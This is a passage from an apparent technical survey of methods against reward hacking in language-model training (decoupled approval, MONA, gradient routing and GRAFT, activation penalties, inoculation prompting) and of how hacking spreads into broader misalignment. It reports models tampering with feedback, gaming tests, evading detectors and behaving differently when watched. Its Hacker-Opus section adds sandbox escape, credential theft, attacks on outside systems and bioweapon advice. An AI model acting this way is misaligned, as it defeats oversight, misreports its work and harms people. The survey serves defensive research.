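MONA stops later rewards from reinforcing earlier actions, but a policy can still benefit from manipulating the approval it receives for its current action. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) had already addressed this. Its method also trains agents on a supervisor's approval of single actions, but separates the action the agent takes from the one the supervisor evaluates. At each step, the policy independently samples an action $a$ to carry out and a query $k$. The supervisor says how good $k$ would be, and the update changes only the probability of $k$.

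Suppose an agent can either work, which deserves an approval of 1, or tamper with the device that records approval, which deserves 0. Tampering adds 10 to whatever the device records. If training used the approval of the action taken, tampering would earn 10 and work 1. With decoupling, the action queried for approval is chosen independently of the action taken. If the agent tampers a fifth of the time, tampering adds an average of 2 to every query, so work receives 3 and tampering 2, and training still favours work.

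The proof follows the same reasoning. Let $\delta(s,k)$ be the supervisor's real approval and $c$ the amount that tampering adds. The expected update is

$$\mathbb{E}[(\delta(s,k)+c)\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(k\mid s)]=\mathbb{E}[\delta(s,k)\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(k\mid s)]+\mathbb{E}[c]\;\mathbb{E}[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(k\mid s)].$$

The last term is zero because probabilities always add up to 1. Splitting the expectation this way requires $c$ to be independent of $k$, so the guarantee fails if tampering raises the recorded approval of some queries more than others. This would happen, for example, if an agent persuaded its supervisor to approve of tampering.

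Uesato and colleagues tested the method in a simulated 3D world where an agent collects apples. The distance between two blocks represented the feedback, so the agent could alter the feedback by moving the blocks. They also tried a penalty from a neural network trained to detect tampering, which ended the episode when the network detected tampering with high confidence.

| Training | Episodes with tampering | Average true return |
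|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Ordinary, with a detector and penalty | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action taken | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
| Ordinary, with feedback the agent could not alter | 6% | 14.8 |

The agent with secure feedback gained nothing from tampering, so its 6% probably reflects accidental collisions. Decoupled approval matched that figure. The drop from 78% to 18% happened without decoupling, but the shorter horizon may not be the only cause, because the approval came from a network trained on the true rewards. Real supervisors would be less accurate than that network.

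The detector caught all the tampering by a separate agent that was not trained against it. But the agent trained against the penalty learned to move each block a little at a time, and it tampered undetected in 46% of its episodes. Again, a detector's recall on existing hacks did not predict its recall on the hacks that emerged during training.

### Where the two approaches merge

The distinction between changing the reward and limiting what the optimiser learns from is partly a matter of notation. Filtering out flagged rollouts is equivalent to replacing their rewards. MONA can also be described either way, because it is ordinary reinforcement learning with a one-step horizon and a reward that includes approval. Restricting which parameters an update can change is harder to restate as a change of reward, because it alters the update's direction even when every rollout keeps its advantage.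 Gradient routing, for example, confines the effects of flagged samples to parameters that developers can remove after training.

MONA also becomes more like ordinary reinforcement learning as its approval depends more on real outcomes. In one version of the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues based approval on the loan decision made by a frozen copy of a model. The hack returned because the policy learned to write summaries whose tone influenced the frozen model. Even a forecast can bring the hack back. If the overseer consulted a prediction market, traders might notice the hidden nationality, correctly predict a high reward, and lead the overseer to approve the hack. In the extreme case, where the overseer plays out the whole task and reports the final reward as approval, MONA is the same as ordinary reinforcement learning.

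For a developer, it matters more what each remedy needs in advance:

| Remedy | What the developer needs | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Closing a loophole | Knowledge of the loophole | Other loopholes |
| Penalty or filtering | A detector that works on hacks found during training | Hacks that it does not flag |
| Editing a reward model (Liu and colleagues) | Pairs of good and hacked answers | Hacks unlike those in the pairs |
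| Retraining on a split reward (Beigi and colleagues) | A few hundred known hacks | Hacks that use other features |
| MONA (Farquhar and colleagues) | An overseer who can judge where an action leads | Hacks within one step, and missed good strategies |
| Decoupled approval (Uesato and colleagues) | Accurate approval, and tampering that affects all queries equally | Tampering that favours particular queries |

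MONA and decoupled approval are the only methods in the table that need no description or example of a hack. But they depend on an overseer who can judge actions before seeing their results, and that judgement is itself a proxy. If the overseer in the programming task gave higher scores to tests with long comments, MONA would reinforce long comments. A developer would then need to correct the overseer's scoring or penalise the comments, although the hack would be visible within a single step.

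## Methods that redirect or shrink the updates from flagged samples

Unlike filtering, *gradient routing* still lets a flagged rollout change the model, but only in parameters that the developer deletes after training.

*Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) introduced the method as a change to backpropagation, which calculates gradients by working backwards through a network from its output. The network computes its output as usual, but on the way back a mask multiplies the gradient at chosen points by a number that depends on the training example, usually 1 to let the gradient through or 0 to block it. This lets the developer control which examples update which parameters without changing the loss.

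In one experiment, researchers trained a small language model on children's stories and tried to remove what it had learned from stories about forests. They added extra neurons, directed updates from the forest stories towards them, and deleted these neurons after training. When some forest stories were unlabelled, this method reduced the model's ability to predict forest stories more than filtering the labelled ones out of the training data did, but it also made the model worse at predicting other stories.

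Cloud and colleagues explain this with *absorption*. The labelled examples create useful features in the removable neurons. Those features also reduce the network's error on similar unlabelled examples, which makes the network less likely to learn the same features elsewhere. In another model, when only the word "California" was routed to one internal dimension, that dimension also became associated with related words such as "Oregon" and "Sacramento".

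Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, measured how much unlabelled data escapes absorption. They trained a model with 64 million parameters on English and Spanish stories, then tried to remove its knowledge of Spanish. When a fifth of the Spanish text was unlabelled, the model saw 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens. After deletion, it knew about as much Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, which is 0.7% of the unlabelled total. With filtering, it would have been able to learn from all 144 million. Larger models leaked less, but the largest model in this comparison had only 64 million parameters.

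Cloud and colleagues also tried routing in reinforcement learning, with an agent that had to reach a diamond on a small grid and avoid a ghost. The training software could identify the square the agent reached only if that square was under observation, and the agent could see which squares were. When penalised for reaching an observed ghost, the agent learned to avoid observed ghosts and walk to nearby unobserved ones. With routing, observed episodes updated one subnetwork if the agent reached the diamond and another if it reached the ghost, while unobserved episodes updated the whole network. The researchers then used only the diamond subnetwork. With 5% of squares under observation, it did about as well as the other methods did with 30%.

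### Routing with two adapters

Ward and colleagues adapted gradient routing to language models in a method called GRAFT (gradient routing adapter fine-tuning). It works as follows:

1. Freeze the model's original parameters and add two equal sets of new neurons to every layer, the *retain adapter* and the *forget adapter*.
2. Sample rollouts on the target task with both adapters switched on, and let the detector flag suspected hacks.
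3. Calculate advantages from the ordinary rewards. Flagged rollouts keep their full reward, but the average subtracted from every reward comes only from the unflagged ones.
4. Use each unflagged rollout to update both adapters. Use each flagged rollout to update only the forget adapter, at double strength.
5. Alongside this, sample rollouts with only the retain adapter switched on, usually from a separate *anchor* task that has no loophole. Use them to update the retain adapter, so that the model learns to work without the forget adapter.
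6. Delete the forget adapter before anyone uses the model.

Unlike a penalty, the detector never changes a target rollout's reward, so a hack gets no extra reward for escaping detection.

For example, a group of sixteen rollouts might contain eight flagged hacks, two missed hacks, two correct answers and four failures. If the grader gives failures 0 and everything else 1, the average reward of the eight unflagged rollouts is 0.5.

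| Rollouts | Advantage | Weight in the retain adapter's update | Weight in the forget adapter's update |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 flagged hacks | +0.5 | 0 | 2 |
| 2 missed hacks | +0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 correct answers | +0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 failures | −0.5 | 1 | 1 |

These are the advantages before GRAFT divides by the standard deviation. With an average over all sixteen rollouts, the eight that update the retain adapter would have a total advantage of −2, so training would discourage those rollouts more than it reinforced them. The double weight on flagged hacks makes up for the adapter they do not update. Without the double weight, flagged hacks would spread more slowly than missed ones, and the detector would again act as a mild penalty.

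Apart from overall scale, the retain adapter's weights and advantages are the same under GRAFT as under filtering. GRAFT differs in keeping the forget adapter on during rollouts and gradient calculation. Any improvement over filtering on the target task must therefore come from what the forget adapter does during training.

### Hacks outside the detector's view

Ward and colleagues tested GRAFT on Qwen3-8B in the arithmetic game from *Countdown-Code*. The detector caught every case where the model replaced a test with one that always passes, but no other hacks, such as removing the check that the model uses each number once or changing the problem to an easier one. The starting model, fine-tuned on examples that included some hacks, hacked in 4.7% of its answers.

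Under a penalty, the undetected hack of removing the number check reached about 26% of rollouts. Ward and colleagues illustrated the danger by choosing the run with the highest proxy reward minus twice the rate of detectable hacks. With GRAFT excluded, this rule picked a penalised model that hacked in 28% of rollouts.

During training with GRAFT, the model replaced the test in up to 38% of rollouts. Deleting the forget adapter afterwards reduced hacking of all kinds to nearly zero. On a version of the game without a loophole, the resulting model's solve rate was about 16 percentage points higher than the starting model's, a gain similar to that of the best other method. In another comparison in the paper, GRAFT had a hacking rate of 1.6% and scored 79.2% on the task, while the starting model scored 60.2%.

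Deleting an adapter was not enough to stop the hacking when every rollout had updated both adapters. The model improved just as much at the task, but it still hacked in about 22% of rollouts after the deletion. Training on only the anchor task, a set of LeetCode problems, did not teach the model to hack but improved its arithmetic only slightly. The results for GRAFT are averages over eight runs, and those for the other methods are averages over three.

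GRAFT's lead depended on how many prompts allowed hacking. When only half did, the other methods improved and all reached about the same solve rate. In that setting, inoculation prompting, which needs no detector during training, matched GRAFT on both measures.

### Six small tasks and a larger model

Ward and colleagues also trained SmolLM2-135M, a very small language model, on six simple tasks. In one, the model answered questions such as what colour a banana is, and the proxy reward gave an extra 0.1 points for each of the words "indeed", "actually", "exactly" and "quite". The detector caught every word except "indeed". With a penalty, the model consistently put "indeed" in its answers.

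Across the six tasks, penalties and filtering removed most detectable hacks but left high rates of undetectable ones. GRAFT had the lowest hacking rates, although models trained with it often learned the task less well than models trained with a penalty. This pattern also held when the detector flagged only a random 50%, 25% or 10% of the hacks it could recognise.

These tasks test routing combined with a reward penalty. Ward and colleagues had difficulty designing separate anchor tasks for such a weak model, so they took the anchor rollouts from the same tasks and applied a 2-point penalty to flagged hacks. The detector therefore changed the reward in a fifth of the rollouts. Without anchor rollouts, performance fell to near zero on two tasks and below the starting model's on a third. In the arithmetic game, omitting them made no significant difference.

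The largest test used supervised fine-tuning instead of reinforcement learning. Ward and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B on recordings of other models doing programming tasks over many turns. Half of the recordings contained hacks, and a random fifth of that half was labelled. The labelled recordings updated only the forget adapter, and nearly all the others updated both adapters. The trained model was then evaluated on 99 new tasks with loopholes, and in some runs the prompt explicitly asked it to exploit them.

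| Training | Tasks hacked when the prompt asked for hacks |
|---|---|
| None | About 30% |
| All hacks removed from the data | About 30% |
| Both adapters learn from everything, one deleted | About 80% |
| GRAFT | 0% |

GRAFT also matched the correct-solution rate of the model trained on perfectly filtered data. Refusing to hack on request is not necessarily desirable, since the model is ignoring an instruction. Ward and colleagues present the refusals only as evidence that GRAFT can weaken a tendency.

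Without the request, the results are much less clear. Most methods hacked on fewer than about 5% of tasks, including the version without routing, which also solved more tasks than GRAFT. Ward and colleagues trained only one model with each method, so differences between methods could partly reflect chance in training. The GRAFT model hacked on none of 99 tasks, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%.

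### Three possible explanations

Missed hacks still earn high rewards and update the retain adapter, so it is not obvious why GRAFT removes them. Ward and colleagues offer three explanations.

One is that the policy samples fewer undetectable hacks because it is already using a detectable one. With both adapters on, the policy learns roughly as it would without a detector. In the earlier example, hack B scored above average only after filtering or a penalty had acted on hack A. Under GRAFT, B should stay slightly below average, so it remains rare while the policy relies on A.

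This explanation fits the arithmetic game, where the undetectable hacks never became common during training. It cannot explain the fine-tuning result, because the recordings contained a fixed number of unlabelled hacks. It also cannot explain the results on the small tasks where the policy kept producing undetectable hacks throughout training.

Another explanation is that each undetected hack changes the model less, because an example has a smaller effect if the model already assigns it a high probability. In the two-behaviour model, a fine-tuning example of the hack raises the hack's logit by $1-p$, where $p$ is the hack's current probability. If the forget adapter has already raised $p$ to 0.9, the logit rises by 0.1, compared with almost 1 for a rare hack. Ward and colleagues call this *inoculation* because inoculation prompting may work the same way, with a prompt in place of the adapter.

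In the fine-tuning experiment, Ward and colleagues tested a fixed version of this idea, the *inoculation adapter*. They trained the forget adapter on labelled hacks, froze it, and then trained the retain adapter on the other recordings. GRAFT did better, which suggests that inoculation by a fixed adapter does not fully explain GRAFT's performance. The forum post *inoculation adapters improve upon inoculation prompting* reports that such adapters suppress unwanted traits more strongly than prompts do, but that the basic version preserves wanted traits less well than other methods.

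The remaining explanation is absorption, in which the forget adapter takes most of each update. Suppose a neuron in the forget adapter already responds with strength 1 to a chance to hack, while the closest neuron in the retain adapter responds with strength 0.1. A gradient step changes each neuron's output weight in proportion to the neuron's response, and that change is multiplied by the response again when the neuron contributes to the output. The two neurons' contributions to the hack therefore grow in the ratio $1^2$ to $0.1^2$, or 100 to 1, so deleting the forget adapter removes about 99% of the increase in hacking that the step produced.

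The best evidence for absorption comes from supervised pretraining. Shilov and colleagues found that unlabelled Spanish text produced much larger relative updates in the removable parameters than unlabelled English text. Ward and colleagues did not see such a clear separation in exploratory tests on their small tasks, and describe their evidence for absorption as weak.

### When routing fails

All three explanations require the flagged hacks to be common enough, or similar enough to the missed ones, to affect how the model learns the missed ones. In one of the small tasks, adding three-digit numbers, the detector originally caught the word "indeed", which appeared in most early hacks. When Ward and colleagues made it catch the other three words and miss "indeed", the model trained with GRAFT hacked about 60% of the time. A similar swap made little difference in two other tasks, where the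 detector could still catch a substantial share of the hacks.

GRAFT also fails if the hack completely replaces honest solutions in the rollouts. In one version of a sorting task, the proxy rewarded the model for copying the list unchanged on some prompts. The model could not easily tell which prompts these were, so it copied every list. The rollouts then contained no correctly sorted lists for training to reinforce. GRAFT could not prevent this because it leaves the hack's reward unchanged. A penalty taught the task slightly better because it made sorting worthwhile on more prompts.

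Even when hacking stays under control, the model can lose skill when the developer deletes the forget adapter. Correct answers update both adapters, so part of what they teach is deleted too. False alarms increase this loss, because a wrongly flagged answer updates only the forget adapter. Ward and colleagues found that LoRA, a widely used adapter that adds a correction to an existing weight matrix, separated the behaviours less well than their extra neurons did. Two corrections to the same matrix tend to receive similar updates from unflagged rollouts and so learn similar things.

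The successes are informative for a developer only to the extent that the tests are typical. Ward and colleagues deliberately chose tasks and detectors for which a penalty leads to undetectable hacks, and they did not measure how often that happens in practice. Their reinforcement learning detectors were simple rules with clearly defined blind spots, whereas a language-model judge may make less predictable errors. The reinforcement learning tasks all ended after a single answer, and the models trained on them had at most 8 billion parameters.

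### Shrinking the advantage of shortcut-like rollouts

A developer can also reduce the advantage that drives a suspected hack's update, instead of choosing which parameters the hack can update. Wu and Tang (2026) do this in *When Reward Hacking Rebounds*, using a signal from the model's activations. They trained Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.2-3B, which have 3 to 4 billion parameters, with the LeetCode loophole that lets a model replace the tests.

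The title refers to how hacking returned. Early attempts to replace the tests failed, and from about step 10 to step 25 both models mostly tried to solve the problems. They then went back to replacing the tests, this time with print statements that could not fail.

Wu and Tang traced the return of hacking to a shortage of reward from honest solutions. When they limited the number of correct programs that could contribute to each update, hacking returned sooner at lower limits. On easier problems, Phi-4-mini kept solving honestly and never returned to hacking, but Llama-3.2-3B, which solved fewer of them, did return to it.

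To measure whether a rollout resembled a shortcut, they wrote 80 pairs of sentences unrelated to programming. One sentence in each pair described gaming a measure, such as closing support tickets without fixing anything, and the other described doing the work properly. Using 60 of the pairs, they subtracted the model's average hidden state for the honest sentences from its average for the shortcut sentences, which gave a direction $d$ in the space of hidden states. This direction ranked the two sentences correctly in all 20 remaining pairs, and it hardly changed during reinforcement learning.

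A rollout with hidden state $h_i$ has a shortcut score of $h_i\cdot d$. The training software converts this into $z_i$, the number of standard deviations by which the score exceeds the average for its group. It then changes the reward $r_i$ of each rollout with a positive $z_i$ in one of two ways:

$$r_i'=r_i-\alpha z_i\qquad\text{or}\qquad r_i'=r_i\,(1-\alpha\,\sigma(z_i)),$$

where $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ and $\alpha$ sets the strength. GRPO calculates the advantages from these new rewards.

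Wu and Tang describe taking $h_i$ from the last token of the prompt, but that description cannot be right. The hidden state there is identical for every rollout in a group, so every $z_i$ would be zero and the method would do nothing. The method had large effects, so the code presumably used hidden states from the answers.

The table shows results on LeetCode. The hacking rates come from evaluations in which the models could still replace the tests, and the solve rates come from evaluations in which they could not.

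| Method | Hacking, Phi-4-mini | Solved, Phi-4-mini | Hacking, Llama-3.2-3B | Solved, Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 99.9% | 1.2% | 78.9% | 1.9% |
| Subtracting from the reward | 64.8% | 4.2% | 47.8% | 3.0% |
| Penalty from a language-model judge | 31.6% | 8.1% | 23.6% | 4.3% |
| Multiplying the reward | 24.9% | 12.0% | 15.1% | 5.1% |
| Loophole closed during training | 2.5% | 15.2% | 1.9% | 6.8% |

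The multiplying version also reduced hacking from 79.0% to 18.1% in Qwen3-4B and from 75.2% to 16.0% in Qwen3-8B, but these tests had no judge for comparison.

### A penalty under another name

Wu and Tang call the method *advantage modification* and describe it as discounting the advantages of suspected hacks. But both versions subtract from the reward an amount that depends on the shortcut score. In the multiplying version, that amount is $\alpha\,\sigma(z_i)\,r_i$. The method therefore fits the definition of a penalty term, and the strategic argument about penalties fully applies to it.

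"Discounting" also understates the size of the change. For a hack that would otherwise earn 3.5 points, the new reward is:

| $z_i$ | Subtracting, $\alpha=2$ | Multiplying, $\alpha=1$ | Multiplying, $\alpha=2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 3.50 | 3.50 | 3.50 |
| 0.1 | 3.30 | 1.66 | −0.17 |
| 1 | 1.50 | 0.94 | −1.62 |
| 2 | −0.50 | 0.42 | −2.67 |

A failed program that compiles earns 0.5. With the multiplying version at $\alpha=1$, most hacks with above-average scores still earn more than that, and Phi-4-mini hacked 84.0% of the time. At $\alpha=2$, every such hack earns less than zero, and the rate dropped to 24.9%. The usual condition for a penalty, that a hack must earn less than honest work, therefore explains the sharp drop without giving activations any special role.

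The comparison with the judge also leaves open whether activations are a better signal. The subtracting version used the same activations as the multiplying one but did much worse than the judge, so the form of the penalty mattered at least as much as the source of its signal. Wu and Tang attribute the judge's weaker results to its acting only at inference time, when the trained model is in use. If so, the judge was not a training penalty, and we can infer little from the comparison about how the two would perform in that role.

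Because the score is relative to the group, some answers in a group of honest ones will always score above average and lose their whole reward or more. A fixed threshold would avoid this. Suppose half of the answers have $z_i=1$ and half have $z_i=-1$, regardless of whether they are correct. At $\alpha=2$, the multiplying version then reduces the average lead of correct programs over failed ones from 3 points to 0.81. The lead remains positive, which may be why the penalty did little harm when Wu and Tang trained models without the loophole. Phi-4-mini solved 15.0% of the test problems with the penalty and 15.2% without it.

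If every rollout in a group is a hack, those with below-average scores keep all 3.5 points. Training then reinforces these hacks, which look less like shortcuts to the model, and the group has no honest answer to reinforce instead. Wu and Tang penalise only above-average scores so that a policy gains nothing by lowering a score that is already below average. But in the example, lowering a hack's score from above the group's average to below it still raises the hack's reward from −1.62 to 3.5, so the policy still has an incentive to evade the measurement.

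It is also uncertain how well such a direction recognises hacks. Wu and Tang found clearly higher shortcut scores for hacks than for other rollouts. The forum post *Can steering vectors drive gradient routing?* tested similar directions as detectors for gradient routing, with Qwen3-4B and the same LeetCode loophole, and found them too imprecise. The post used a checkpoint from when the model had only just begun to hack, whereas Wu and Tang followed runs in which hacking took over. A direction could distinguish hacks from other rollouts well late in training but be of little use at the start, when hacks are easiest to prevent.

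The post reports more success with a method that flags no rollouts and uses pairs of hacked and clean solutions to set the starting values of two adapters. In a small experiment with 32 test prompts, deleting the adapter that started closer to the hacked solutions reduced hacking from 52.9% to 19.5%.

*Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) reports stronger results for penalties based on activations. In a version of the arithmetic game that prohibited a behaviour called peeking, filtering out rollouts with peeking did not reliably prevent it, but changing the reward according to an internal direction reduced it to 0.4% of rollouts or less. Models scored on their own activations solved 48% to 60% of problems honestly, compared with 71% when the score came from a frozen copy of the original model reading the same rollouts. A frozen copy also prevents the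 policy from lowering its score by changing how it represents the same text, so it has to write something different.

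## What a learned hack does outside training, and how often released models hack

Several different rules could produce the same hack. The LeetCode model that replaced the tests might have learned to define a function called `run_tests()`, to do whatever raises its score, or to disregard what the user wants. All three rules lead to the same program and the same 3.5 points, so the reward does not favour one over another, but they lead to different behaviour elsewhere. The first is harmless where no such function exists, the second leads to new hacks wherever the model's output is scored, and the third could affect an ordinary conversation.

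*Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* (2026) found that learned exploits transferred in "structured but limited ways". Other models also picked up the exploits by imitating a model that had them, but in several cases the exploits were more persistent in models that had learned them through reinforcement learning.

### From hacking to broader misbehaviour

Training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour can make it behave worse in unrelated settings. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes this as *emergent misalignment*. In 2025, researchers fine-tuned a model to write insecure code without telling the user, and it went on to praise Nazis, lie about facts and give dangerous medical advice.

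*School of Reward Hacks* (2025) trained a model on examples of gaming harmless tasks. *Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025) repeated the experiment, and its model also gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions. Training on similar examples without hacks does not have this effect.

In these experiments, people or other models wrote the bad examples. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported in November 2025 that a model could also become misaligned after learning to hack during reinforcement learning. The model was told about the hacks either in a prompt that asked it not to use them or through earlier training on invented articles and blog posts. It then trained on coding tasks where the hacks worked. Models that learned to hack also misbehaved on unrelated tests. Later training on human preferences left the misbehaviour in place in some contexts, while inoculation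 prompting reduced it substantially.

In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) repeated the work with open models at the UK AI Security Institute. Their tasks allowed three hacks: returning an object that compares as equal to anything, ending the program with a success code before the tests run, and changing the test report to "passed". The table shows how often some of the resulting models gave misaligned responses. The first three rows come from the most misaligned runs that used prompts.

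| Model | Source of the hacks | General questions | Questions about alignment | Disrupting a monitor | Framing a colleague |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B | Prompt | 2.1% | 3.0% | 1.0% | 18.0% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | Prompt | 1.3% | 1.0% | 18.0% | 4.0% |
| Olmo 32B | Prompt | 1.2% | 3.0% | 7.0% | 27.0% |
| Olmo 7B | Documents | 2.5% | 5.5% | 4.0% | 65.0% |
| Olmo 32B | Documents | 2.1% | 1.5% | 9.0% | 25.0% |

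The models learned to hack in most runs, but misalignment was inconsistent and appeared mainly in the last two tests. Hacking was not its only source, since training on the documents raised misalignment in two of the four models before any reinforcement learning. MacDiarmid and colleagues had not seen this. In a second run with the documents, Olmo 7B framed a colleague 39% of the time, so chance also had a large effect.

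Golechha and colleagues suggest that three hacks may be too few, because a model can memorise them, whereas a wide variety might push it towards a general habit of seeking reward. The link between hacking and wrongdoing may also be weaker in open models than in Anthropic's.

They also noticed a side effect of the KL penalty. In two pairs of runs that differed only in the size of this penalty, the model with the larger one more often reasoned as if it were solving the problem honestly and then hacked anyway. It also seemed to become less misaligned. If the effect on reasoning holds up in more runs, a KL penalty could make hacks harder to detect by reading the model's reasoning.

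*Shallow Beliefs* (2026), a second open replication, used four or five training runs per condition and found a clearer effect. Hacking increased misalignment, which both inoculation prompting and closing the loopholes reduced. A penalty that stops the hacking should therefore help in the same way as closing the loopholes, but one that leaves an undetected hack in place may not, because the model still earns reward for cheating.

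*Shallow Beliefs* also tried to prevent the spread by training the model on documents that contradicted an association it already had. The model seemed to accept the new belief, but hacking still made it misaligned. Documents that introduced a new association did influence what the model learned from reinforcement learning.

### A model that cheats when it sees a grader

Anthropic's next study had a different result. In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) trained a model of the same class as Claude Opus on 80 of the company's training environments that they knew were hackable. They wanted to approximate a real training run in which the developer had made little effort to prevent hacking.

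The trained model, Hacker-Opus, went well beyond the hacks it had practised. In simulated cybersecurity tests, it broke out of its sandbox, stole credentials, and attacked outside companies' systems to get an answer key. It was willing to tamper with its own reward, and it gave advice on making bioweapons when a grader would reward that. It also behaved similarly to the OpenAI agents that attacked the AI company Hugging Face during an evaluation in July 2026, when tested in a simulation based on that incident. The checkpoint it was trained from never carried out an unauthorised attack.

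Hacker-Opus appeared aligned when there was no clear grader and misbehaviour would earn no reward. Qi and colleagues found no sign that it tried to preserve itself, sabotage research or gain reward beyond the current task. According to the blog Astral Codex Ten, the model refused to help an ordinary user with a terrorist plot, but Anthropic could get it to do such things by telling it that it would be graded and making a grader visible.

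This last result bears on whether a model merely repeats reinforced habits or represents reward and acts to get it. OpenAI defines *reward-seeking* as a model forming a representation of the grader and adjusting its behaviour to what it believes the grader rewards. The gridworld experiments could not distinguish this from habit. The evidence for reward-seeking is much better for Hacker-Opus, which changed its behaviour when researchers introduced a grader and expressed a strong desire to satisfy graders in its written reasoning.

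The evidence that hacking caused the attacks is weaker, because Hacker-Opus both learned to hack and had much more reinforcement learning than its starting checkpoint. Training a second copy on repaired versions of the 80 environments would separate the effects of the two. Qi and colleagues cautiously conclude that hacking in training is a plausible risk factor behind recent incidents.

### Why some hacks spread further than others

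One explanation is that what the model did is easy to excuse. In the original work on insecure code, a model did not become broadly misaligned if users said they needed the code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a class. Astral Codex Ten suggests that satisfying a grader may similarly seem justified, so the model doesn't take on the role of a villain.

Dubiński and colleagues found that such an excuse protects less than it had seemed to. They trained GPT-4.1 on the same educational examples, and it gave almost no misaligned answers to standard questions. When they added wording about preparing materials for a class, 7.1% of its answers were misaligned. GPT-4o showed almost none of this effect.

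*Conditional misalignment* is misbehaviour that appears only with cues from training, and it also occurs when developers dilute bad examples with good ones. GPT-4o trained on 90% insecure code and 10% helpful conversation gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time. The rate was 25.0% when the prompt asked for the answer as a Python string, which resembles the code examples. In another experiment, a fifth of the training data was recipes for poisonous fish dishes and the rest was ordinary recipes. The model gave no misaligned answers to someone bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers to someone bored on a fishing trip were misaligned.

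The same process could explain Hacker-Opus. All of its rewarded hacks happened in tasks with a grader, so a grader was a reliable cue for when cheating was rewarded, just as fish was a reliable cue for poison. A model that already behaves well in conversation can fit this training by changing only what it does when the cue is present.

When MacDiarmid and colleagues described the hacks in a prompt, they told the model not to use them, so training rewarded disobedience along with each hack. This may also have helped the misalignment spread more broadly, but it can't be the whole explanation, because misalignment also followed when the model learned about the hacks from documents.

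Astral Codex Ten attributes a different account to the pseudonymous writer Nostalgebraist. In this account, reflexes such as a clickbait writing style carry over from graded tasks to everyday use, while long plans to get a high score appear only where there is a score to get. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) describes one such reflex. One of OpenAI's reward models gave higher scores to answers that mentioned goblins and similar creatures. Models trained with it learned to mention them, and newer models picked up the habit when they were fine-tuned on those answers.

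A model could well respond differently to a safety test than to a grader that rewards cheating, so a developer who runs only safety tests could miss misalignment. Golechha and colleagues found that one of their misaligned models, an open model, behaved better when told it was being evaluated, though the effect was small and uncertain. Mentioning a grader made Hacker-Opus behave worse. Qi and colleagues say that Hacker-Opus is very hard to identify as misaligned from normal alignment evaluations.

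### Inoculation prompting

If the effect of a hack depends on the context in which the model learns it, a developer could change that context instead of the reward. Inoculation prompting does this by asking for the unwanted behaviour only during training.

In a simple example, Tan and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on maths answers written in both Spanish and capital letters. When every training example included the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered other questions in English, still often in capitals. When the instruction was about capitals instead, the model answered in Spanish without the capitals.

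They suggest that the instruction makes the Spanish less surprising, which reduces the pressure on the model to change its behaviour everywhere. A simple calculation shows how this could work. Let the logit of a hack be $g$ without the training prompt and $g+c$ with it. Every training example is a hack written after the prompt, so $g$ and $c$ receive the same gradient. Suppose $g$ starts at −4, a hack rate of 1.8%, and training stops when the model assigns hacks 99% probability under the training prompt.

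| Addition to the training prompt | Starting $c$ | Final $g$ | Hack rate without the addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | none | 4.6 | 99% |
| Unrelated instruction | 0 | 0.3 | 57% |
| Request for the hack | 6 | −2.7 | 6% |

Even an unrelated instruction helps, because the model ties half of what it learns to that instruction. Asking for the hack helps more, because the model already hacks 88% of the time when asked and has little left to learn.

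Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) tested the method on four supervised tasks in another paper called *Inoculation Prompting*. In one, they trained Qwen2-7B entirely on programs that passed a visible test by returning a fixed value. With two of the four inoculation prompts, the trained model wrote correct programs more often than before training. It presumably learned Python syntax and how to follow instructions from the hacked examples without adopting the hack.

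In another task, Wichers and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B to score restaurant reviews. Every training review that mentioned ambience was positive and all the others were neutral or negative, so the model could use ambience as a spurious shortcut. They then tested it on reviews with the opposite pattern. Training prompts that told the model to give higher scores to reviews mentioning ambience recovered most of the accuracy lost to the shortcut. Prompts that named a different feature, such as food, did much worse.

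The other two tasks concerned sycophancy and abusive replies. Across the tasks, prompts that drew out more of the unwanted behaviour before training tended to suppress it better afterwards, with correlations of 0.57 to 0.90. The small model above predicts this. This pattern did not hold for Qwen2-7B, which had not been trained to follow instructions and did not follow the prompts asking it to hack.

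### What inoculation leaves behind

The wording of an inoculation prompt can matter a lot. In the sycophancy task, "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked well, but changing "Behave" to "Respond" made it much less effective. Inoculation also seemed to weaken with longer training. In two of the six models Wichers and colleagues checked, inoculation made the model more likely to misbehave when asked to.

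A training prompt also suppresses only the behaviour it describes. When Tan and colleagues trained models on insecure code or reward hacks with the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant", broad misalignment largely disappeared, but the models still wrote insecure code or hacked once the instruction was removed. To prevent a hack, a developer would have to describe it in the prompt, which requires knowing what it is.

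Inoculation can also create new triggers. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code with the same "evil assistant" instruction. The model later gave misaligned answers under harmless instructions such as "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI", although the original model did not. In the small model, this would happen if part of $c$ belonged to general features of the training prompt, such as a short statement about what kind of assistant the model is.

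A more extreme experiment trained a model on data that led it to adopt Hitler's persona when a question had a particular format. Without inoculation, the model called itself Hitler in 31% of its answers to questions in that format. Training with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" reduced this to at most 1% in seven of ten runs. But repeating the instruction after training raised the rate to nearly 100%, and even telling the model never to adopt unexpected characters often triggered the persona.

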